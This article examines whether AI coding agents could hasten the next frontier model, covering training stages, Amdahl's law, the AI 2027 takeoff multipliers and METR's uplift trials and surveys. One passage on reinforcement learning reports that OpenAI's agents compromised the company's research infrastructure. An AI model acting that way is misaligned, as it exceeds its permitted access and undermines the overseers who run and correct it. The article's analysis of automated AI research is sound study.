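# Could AI coding tools speed up the next frontier model? The bottlenecks between faster coding and an intelligence explosion

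## How is a frontier model built, and what part of the work is code?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that build these models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of its newly merged code by May 2026. Whether this speeds up the next frontier model depends on how much of the work is coding and on what developers have to wait for once the code is written.

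### Training, inference and compute

Frontier models are large neural networks that process text as short pieces called tokens. Training sets the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the first stage, software feeds the network a stretch of text, measures the error in its prediction of each next token (the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Inference means running a trained network to get answers from it. A chatbot that summarises a letter and a coding agent that looks for a bug both use inference compute ("compute" means computing power).

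Developers spend experimental compute on trial runs that help them decide how to train the model they will release. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models, describes a typical case. For most of its comparisons of design choices, the team trained models with one billion parameters on 45 billion tokens each. One such run took about a day and a half on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

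Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate it with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss on the same chips by a factor of 700. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller measure would also cover performance on practical tasks and how gains vary with model size.

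### From raw data to release

Many developers keep the details of their training private. Hugging Face's account of how it built SmolLM3 is unusually open, but that model has only three billion parameters, while Kimi K2, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion. The main stages are similar at both sizes, but mistakes cost more at the larger one.

A team begins by collecting web pages, program code and other text, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how much of each kind to include. The code at this stage consists of crawlers, filters and classifiers that score pages for quality. Hugging Face rates data curation as by far the most influential part of training a language model, apart from how often a team gets to train one. The team has to wait for trial results to learn which data to use, because judgement alone is not enough. Scientific preprints, for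 example, are full of knowledge but can make a small model worse, apparently because their style is so narrow. The team may also have to wait for specialists to write demonstrations, or for new text to be written. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

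The next step is to run small experiments called ablations, in which researchers train a small model, change one thing, train it again and compare the results. One ablation for SmolLM3 tested a change to attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Standard attention stores a lot of intermediate data in memory during inference, and a variant called grouped-query attention stores less. To check whether the variant reduced quality, the team trained a three-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* reports that the variant matched the standard version. A change like this may need only a few edited lines in a settings file, but the chips then take days to run the test. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, which together with debugging used more than half as much chip time as the final run.

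A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so developers also run scaling tests. They repeat promising changes at larger sizes or with more data, then extrapolate from the results to the full model. Hugging Face found that developers can confidently rule out a change that hurts at small scale, but need to test a gain for longer before relying on it. Full-size tests cost too much for the largest models. Moonshot's team ran some of its ablations for Kimi K2 on a model with three billion parameters. It is an open question how well such small runs can substitute for large ones at the frontier, and Chan and colleagues say that settling it would take more data. People choose which changes to test at larger scale, then wait for chips and results.

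The final training run needs few people. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. They would need software for distributed training, which coordinates many chips to train one model. Megatron-LM, a widely used framework, has about 93,000 lines of code in its core, and Nanotron, which Hugging Face wrote for its own models, has about 15,000. Engineers write and test most of that code before the run begins. During the run they monitor the loss, deal with failures and look for bugs that earlier tests missed. SmolLM3's main run used 384 chips for 30 days, and an unexpected problem at scale had already forced the team to restart after one trillion tokens. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. A coding agent may help prevent a failed run or find a bug sooner,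 but once the run is going well, the team mostly waits for the chips to finish.

Pretraining produces a network that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent, partly by training on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For a programming task, a grader can run the model's code and check the output. Engineers therefore write large numbers of training environments, which consist of tasks, simulated workspaces and graders. The method suits mathematics and coding, where feedback is fast and easy to verify. Biology is harder because the feedback may have to come from slow, expensive work in the physical world. Developers can also post-train the same base model repeatedly, which Chan and colleagues mention as one possible way around long training runs, though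 nobody knows how much it would help.

Reinforcement learning can stall for reasons unrelated to the speed of coding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down the container service that it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

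Evaluation happens throughout the process and is also a separate stage before release. Teams write test suites, run the model on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with known answers) and check for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. They have to wait for evidence, and then for people to decide what it permits. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI had preliminary signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and moved work on the model into more secure environments. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers shifted most of that capacity to other models, so the company's total chip use for reinforcement learning barely changed, but work on its most advanced model slowed.

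To release a model, a developer needs software that serves it to many users at once, product code (the apps, interfaces and integrations those users see), and enough chips for inference. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to deploy a system.

### Choosing an idea and making it run

Almost every stage involves code, but writing it is only one of the jobs. Anthropic divides the making of a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering covers the code, the infrastructure and the supervision of training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. In the attention example, a researcher suspects that a more efficient mechanism might lose no quality, and judges whether one trial is enough to trust. An engineer implements the mechanism correctly, launches the training job and finds out why it crashed. One person often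 does both jobs.

Coding agents are strongest at engineering. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days.

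OpenAI's records of agent use show a similar division. They use a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI research and development into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January 2026 the agents' output for OpenAI's researchers was mainly code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. These figures count tokens, so they are a better guide to where the agents' effort goes than to its value, since an important decision may take very few tokens.

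People disagree about how much the remaining human part matters. Anthropic says that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which agents increasingly do. This is a company's view of its own field, though a plausible one. Hugging Face, however, warns that a perfect experiment on an irrelevant question wastes as much compute as a sloppy one on an important question. Even incremental progress depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth the compute and which results to trust.

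### From suggested lines to agents

The first widely used coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot, completed a programmer's lines of code. OpenAI built a model called Codex for Copilot in 2021. From about 2023, engineers at Anthropic asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their editors by hand. Coding agents made this copying unnecessary. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched as a research preview in February 2025, can edit files, run the code and correct its own errors. Agents now work for hours and hand parts of a job to other agents. Their progress is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. At a 50% success rate, Anthropic cites a time horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. By mid-August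 2026, the research organisation at OpenAI was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed at least one human intervention.

### The intelligence explosion and three separate claims

The idea that machines might speed up their own development is much older than AI coding tools. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall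 far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

Good's argument relies on repetition. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes one AI creating a second, which creates a third, each better than its predecessor at AI research and everything else. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's word "unquestionably". Better designers do not guarantee faster progress if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the work must wait for things that intelligence alone does not supply, such as compute or data.

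Writers also define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for the mathematical case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The usual meaning is closer to Chan's: AI-driven progress that keeps accelerating and soon makes systems far more capable than humans.

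"Recursive self-improvement" is an even looser term. Ord applies it to everything from slight AI help to full automation, while Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Readers therefore can't always tell from the phrase which of three claims a writer is making.

AI already helps to build AI, through the coding agents used at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a modest claim, since many technologies contribute to their own improvement. For example, engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips.

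Anthropic says it has not reached the point where AI builds AI without people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes demonstrated help with research from evidence of a reliable, sustained and highly autonomous process of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, but say companies might still employ people after that because of regulation or slow adoption.

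The remaining claim is that AI progress would keep getting faster even if human labour and compute stopped growing, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation does not guarantee this. Suppose that each new model doubles the amount of research a company completes in a month. If the next equal improvement takes three times as much research as the last, it arrives after one and a half times as long, whether or not any people are involved. If it takes only one and a half times as much research, it arrives in three quarters of the time. Acceleration also does not strictly require full automation, since a fixed number of people could keep doing part of the work while the AI around them improved.

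A high share of AI-written code is direct evidence only that AI helps to build AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the course of automated AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how far they have automated AI research and development, for example by looking at how researchers divide their time, and how that automation affects the pace of AI progress.

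## How could faster coding bring the next model sooner?

AI developers improve their models largely through repeated small experiments. If coding takes up much of the time each experiment needs, faster coding lets a team run more experiments and find the improvements needed for the next model sooner.

### From faster code to an earlier model

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at a leading AI company. Most of the computing power goes to one big training run. Several teams share the rest, and each team does about one small training run a week. Between those runs, people write code and debug it with even smaller runs. With a coding agent, a team can have its next experiment ready as soon as the last one ends, so it can test ideas sooner.

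Faster coding doesn't automatically mean that the whole company runs more experiments. While one team writes code, the chips are usually busy with another team's work. Running more experiments requires idle chips, smaller runs, or fewer failed runs. Coding agents can help with failed runs by looking for bugs before an experiment starts, then watching it and stopping it when something goes wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that even medium-sized experiments at frontier companies commonly ran overnight with nobody watching. A bug that appears at midnight in such a run can waste eight hours of chip time.

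Agents also let one engineer take on more work. According to Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so Claude's work gave it extra fixes rather than saving it four years.

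Anthropic's broader argument starts from the claim that most AI progress is incremental work that agents can increasingly do. It also argues that progress would speed up even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems. People would spend most of their time setting directions and Claude would do the rest, so each person would direct far more work than before. This is the strongest version of the argument because it does not require AI to have any important ideas.

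But Anthropic also says that large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets results. Coding agents are tools, but writing code faster does not supply more chips, which are resources. The gain therefore depends on how much of the time between models goes into coding.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, is a formula for how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it does. Suppose that making a model takes one unit of time and that coding accounts for a share p of it. Everything else takes 1 − p. If coding becomes s times as fast, it takes p/s, and the whole process takes (1 − p) + p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up:

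speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As coding gets faster, p/s shrinks towards zero. The speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p) but cannot exceed it.

In an invented example, a company takes 12 months to produce a new model: four months of coding, three of waiting for experiments, three of final training and two of testing. The stages follow one another, so p, the share of time spent coding, is one third.

| Speed of coding | Time spent coding | Everything else | Total | Speed-up |
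|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 1x |
| 2 times as fast | 2 months | 8 months | 10 months | 1.2x |
| 4 times as fast | 1 month | 8 months | 9 months | 1.33x |
| 10 times as fast | 0.4 months | 8 months | 8.4 months | 1.43x |
| Instant | 0 months | 8 months | 8 months | 1.5x |

The first fourfold improvement in coding speed saves three months, and all further improvements together can save only one more. The result also depends heavily on p. If coding took eight of the 12 months, instant coding would cut the cycle to four months, a threefold speed-up.

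Coding may account for a much smaller share of the time it takes to develop a model than of a researcher's working day. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, which was roughly the median answer among people he asked. But training runs continue through nights and weekends, and a company may have to wait weeks for one whatever its staff are doing.

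Faster coding can also lengthen other stages. At Anthropic, human code review became a new bottleneck as the amount of code grew. If extra review added one month to the invented cycle, coding four times as fast would bring the total to ten months instead of nine. Agents can do some of the reviewing too. Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

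### When cheap code changes the work

Amdahl's formula is accurate when a developer does the same work in the same order as before. The main objection to using it to predict a small gain is that faster coding gives people reasons to change the work itself.

Kwa uses a more general model in which researchers can move their time between coding and other tasks. The model includes an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of zero, where code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Suppose researchers spend half their time on each. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and get twice as much of it done, but they could use only twice as much code.

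Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents. Fixed proportions cannot explain an eightfold rise if all the new code is as useful as the old code. For the amount of useful code to have only doubled, at least three quarters of the new code would have to add nothing. Kwa thinks some of it may add little, because AI can write longer code for the same function and people build tools they barely need. He still considers strict fixed proportions implausible, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

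Faster coding can also change the order of work. In the invented cycle, testing begins only after training ends. A team with plenty of coding help could write its tests earlier and try them on saved copies of the partly trained model. It could also build a small experiment to answer one narrow question, instead of reusing a larger test because that needs less new code.

Better code can shorten training itself. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold gain. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how inefficient the starting program was and don't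 measure speed-ups of real training. Engineers at frontier companies have already cut much of the easily removed waste from their own software. But a modest gain would still matter. If the final run in the invented cycle went 20% faster, it would take two and a half months instead of three.

Suppose all these changes happen together. Coding takes one month instead of four, smaller experiments cut the waiting from three months to two, better training code cuts the final run from three months to two, and the team does half of its testing while the model trains. The cycle then takes six months, half the original time. This 2x speedup exceeds the 1.5x limit for instant coding alone because the other stages are shorter too. The numbers are still invented, and a company might keep the final run at three months to train a better model instead of releasing sooner.

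Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested a rule of thumb, which Kwa quotes, that the pace of AI research and development is proportional to the speed of research labour raised to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the amount of compute raised to the power of 0.45. With compute fixed, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace, and doubling their speed would raise it by a factor of about 1.46. Unlike Amdahl's law, this rule sets no upper limit on the speedup, but any increase in labour speed brings a proportionally smaller increase in progress. The exponents are estimates, and a lower one for labour would make coding agents matter less.

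### The multipliers in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others released in April 2025, is the best-known forecast in which faster coding leads to much faster AI progress. Its *Takeoff Forecast* describes what happens after AI takes over coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of five means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. They count only improvements in software, such as better training methods, and assume that compute for training does not grow.

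Their chain has four milestones. For each one, they estimate the multiplier and how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI help.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Time for humans alone to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All coding in AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers | 5x | 4 years, with a 15% chance that no gap exists |
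| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher, faster and more cheaply | 25x | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level vastly above the best humans | 250x | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task at a level vastly above the best humans | 2,000x | Not applicable |

The multipliers greatly shorten these periods. Humans alone might need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, but with a multiplier that starts at five and rises towards 25, the simulation's median is about 0.3 years. The forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and its median date for artificial superintelligence is April 2028. The estimates are very uncertain, and for the final gap, the 80% range for humans alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

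The fivefold figure for a superhuman coder bears most directly on coding tools. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's demanding definition, a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding as a whole would go about 100 times faster. Research would speed up much less, because people would still have to wait for experiments and discuss what the results mean.

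Kokotajlo and Lifland build the estimate from several effects. The largest, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from giving more chips to the best project. Suppose a company's most valuable team has 20% of the compute for experiments. If the company gave it all of the compute, the team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would often sit idle until new code was ready. With nearly instant coding, it might go five times as fast. Running smaller experiments contributes another factor of 1.2 to 2, as does reducing waste from bugs and poor use of chips. More elaborate experiments, which test several things at once, contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then reduce the result by up to a fifth because copies of the same AI would share blind spots. The combined estimate is 5.8x, with a 90% range of 3.4x to 10x, and they settle on 5x.

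In this calculation, most of the gain comes from better use of chips rather than saved coding time. By Amdahl's formula, instant coding would give a fivefold speed-up only if coding took up 80% of the original process. The estimate therefore depends on faster coding changing how a company does research, as in the reply to Amdahl's law above. Kokotajlo and Lifland say it also relies on guesses. When they applied the same method to the superhuman AI researcher, they got a 417-fold speed-up. They thought this was too high and gave more weight to other methods, which makes the fivefold figure less reliable too.

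To estimate the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher, they first imagined human researchers working 30 times as fast with the same number of chips. Each hour of work would then have a thirtieth of the usual compute. From small, informal surveys, they estimated that this would cut progress per hour of work to about 22% of normal, leaving an overall speed-up of about seven. They multiplied this by three to account for 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 to account for every worker being as good as the best one, then reduced the result to 26x because the AIs would think alike. Another estimate, based on interviews with five current or former employees of frontier AI companies, came to 24x.

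The later multipliers depend mainly on research taste. In another small survey, the median estimate was that a company would make progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the taste of its best researcher rather than its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as better than the best human by twice the gap between the best and median researchers. That multiplies progress by about ten, raising the multiplier from 25x to 250x. Surveys of human researchers cannot show whether gains of this size continue so far above human ability.

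Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* illustrates how several gains could multiply. If AI chose experiments ten times as well, learned five times as much from each, avoided bugs that would have ruined half of them, and needed 1/25 as much compute for each one, progress would be 2,500 times as fast. Each of those improvements would be remarkable by itself.

### Greenblatt's defence

In *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, rejects AI 2027's forecast, partly because he thinks AI research is too messy for faster implementation to speed it up so much. Greenblatt replied in a comment that he agrees automating implementation would not bring the largest speedups, but that AI 2027 does not claim it would. In its forecast, a superhuman coder makes AI research five times faster, and a speedup of 25 times or more requires AI that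 is better than people at all of AI research, including the messy parts.

Greenblatt also argues that the forecast already accounts for the difficulty of getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, since it allows human researchers several years to do it. He thinks three to ten years is more plausible than 30. The field went from AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, to GPT-4 in about ten years, and he considers the remaining gap smaller. He admits that growing compute drove much of that progress, which weakens the comparison because the forecast holds compute fixed.

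Lambert doubts that companies would give billions of dollars' worth of scarce compute to AIs doing research. Greenblatt answers that they would if the AIs found efficiency gains quickly, because the savings could exceed the cost of running the AIs. He estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance already falls by a factor of 9 to 40 each year. His argument holds only if the AIs make fast progress, which is the point in dispute.

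Greenblatt expects a superhuman coder to speed up AI research and development by about three times, compared with five times in AI 2027. He gives no calculation for this figure in his reply, so it is an informed judgement. Even a prominent defender of fast AI progress thus expects a much smaller speedup than a hundredfold gain in coding might suggest.

### Is AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law?

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a response on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection, that a speed-up of 1,000 times or more is possible only if almost every part of the work speeds up enormously. AI development includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and checking safety, as well as designing and running experiments. Some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. In the post's example of 200 activities, AI is far better than people at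 most of them but barely helps with ten that make up 1% of the work. However fast the rest becomes, the whole process can go at most 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated part of this with the example of an AI that chooses experiments superbly but does nothing to speed up their implementation, which takes half of researchers' time. Progress could more than double if each experiment taught researchers ten times as much, because they would need far fewer experiments, even though Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two. The forum post accepts that this can happen when progress is the product of speed and quality. But it argues that AI development has too many different parts for every bottleneck to work this way, and that skill in choosing experiments will probably arrive later than skill in carrying them out.

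Greenblatt's answer in the comments relies on how AI 2027 defines its milestones. A superhuman AI researcher can do everything the best human researchers do, about 30 times faster, so a system that failed at any important research task would not yet have reached the milestone. In the example with 200 activities, the AI would also do the ten difficult ones 30 times faster, which raises the limit from 100x to 3,000x. Greenblatt says anyone who still expects a low limit must argue that computing power will hold research back, since faster workers cannot make an experiment finish sooner on the same chips.

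The post's author accepted that the argument rested largely on a misreading of the milestones. The reply successfully defends the large multipliers, but it makes the milestones harder to reach. If a superhuman AI researcher must handle every task that could cause a delay, developers may take longer to build one. The author and Greenblatt agreed that their remaining disagreement was probably about how long that would take. Greenblatt also conceded that the objection applies to the superhuman coder, because people would still have to do the rest of the research, but he doubted that this would change the overall forecast much.

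The largest multipliers are therefore little evidence of what coding agents alone can do, because they apply to a world in which AI has taken over all of AI research. Informed people disagree about when that might happen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%, but calls the new estimate unstable.

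The AI 2027 team now expects AI to speed up research less in the period before it can do all the coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model did. One comparison attributes about two years of a five-year delay to smaller effects of AI on research before full automation. The old model overestimated these effects because it left out diminishing returns to software research and a programming error made the early speed-ups too large. Another year comes from counting experimental compute as an input, where the old model counted only labour. In the new model, once a shortage of compute for experiments holds the project back, further gains in coding matter "less and less" and better research taste becomes the main source of acceleration.

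## How much faster do coding tools make the people who build AI?

The fivefold speed-up in AI 2027 comes from an AI that does all the coding, whereas the tools AI developers use now still leave much of the work to people. Researchers call the effect of such tools uplift, which is how many times as much work a person gets done with AI as without it. Someone with an uplift of 2x does two weeks' work in one.

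Published estimates of the speedup range from slightly below 1x, meaning AI slows people down, to 12x. Controlled experiments have produced the lowest figures and informal staff polls the highest. Some of the difference arises because the experiments tested older tools.

### A randomised trial in 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 open-source developers between February and June 2025. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

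Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. Developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they could not pick easier ones when AI was allowed. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

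The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of about 0.84x. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed were by chance slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the times they later recorded.

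In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, so the AI could not use that knowledge. Becker and colleagues found evidence that these problems contributed to the slowdown, but the trial was too small to measure how much each one mattered.

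Lack of practice with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

Earlier experiments had found large gains. In one, programmers with AI built a basic web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that this is an unusual task for a professional, and that the models' training data probably included many similar programs. Studies of real workplaces found output increases of 14% to 51%, but they measured output by things such as lines of code, which AI can inflate. In METR's trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, even though they finished more slowly.

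The software that trains frontier models resembles these projects in some ways, because it is also large and its engineers know a lot that is not in the code. But AI researchers also write many short programs for single experiments, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with substantial gains on small, new projects. Current agents are far more capable than those in the trial, so its measurement of AI is now mainly of historical interest. Its finding about people's beliefs is less dated and is relevant to every survey described below.

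### The 2026 follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had started to use agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. These are uplifts of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include zero effect.

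METR considers the figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any problem that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each without AI. AI cuts the time for eight of them by 10% and for the other two by 90%, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

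METR probably made the problem worse by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, work without AI looks quicker than it is. Agents made time harder to record too, because a developer could start an agent on one task and do something unrelated while it ran.

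The same kind of selection had already affected the first trial. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he did not submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended work because it was hard to describe neatly, although AI might have helped more with it. AI may therefore have helped him more across all his work than the 19% slowdown suggests, even if that figure was accurate for the tasks in the trial.

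*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tests how much selection could affect the follow-up's results. The overall speed-up is 6%, but estimates for different kinds of tasks and developers range from 5% to 25%. Giving more weight to the groups with larger gains raises the overall estimate to about 20%. The analyst deliberately chose weights that favor a high estimate and does not offer 20% as a best guess. However, reweighting can't account for tasks that nobody submitted, so the true speed-up could be higher than 20%.

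METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. Better experiments are possible, but each has a drawback. Researchers could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but these would be less like real work. They could also assign some developers to use AI for everything and others to never use it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

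### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid this difficulty because people can answer them without giving up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

The survey asked about speed and value separately. The speed question asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3x. Medians were lower, between 1.4x and 2x, for three questions about value, meaning how much more useful the person's work has become to them, their team or their managers. One asked how many months people would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

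The median gain respondents reported was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure relies on memory, and METR's first trial found a slowdown at about that time, although it tested a narrow group of developers.

Anthropic's staff reported a larger effect when the company polled 130 people across its research teams in March 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, to exclude extra work they did only because AI made it easy.

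The gap between the two surveys is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. Anthropic's survey asked about output, which is closer to METR's question about speed, where the median was 3x, than to its questions about value. Anthropic's researchers also had a very strong model and probably used AI more than most people, and in METR's survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains. The remaining difference could come from a real advantage at Anthropic, greater optimism there, or both.

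### Why self-reports run high

Anthropic expects the true uplift in March to have been somewhat lower than 4x. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases, and cites METR's evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also warns that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The reviewers did not find this reassuring, and said the report left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

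Respondents' estimates are unreliable partly because an engineer who finished a job with an agent has to guess how long it would have taken by hand. In METR's first trial, developers estimated AI's effect on their speed after the study and were wrong by about 40 percentage points. Some said AI made work feel less effortful, which they may have mistaken for speed, but the trial found no clear evidence that this explained the gap.

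AI also changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. With the other 36 hours of work, the week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the academic seems to be working 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, the academic would never have spent 120 hours on a website. If the site is worth little, the week was hardly more valuable than before. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys count such tasks by the time they would have taken by hand. The wording of the March poll discourages this, but even within a project that would have gone ahead anyway, a researcher may build charts and tools that nobody would have made by hand.

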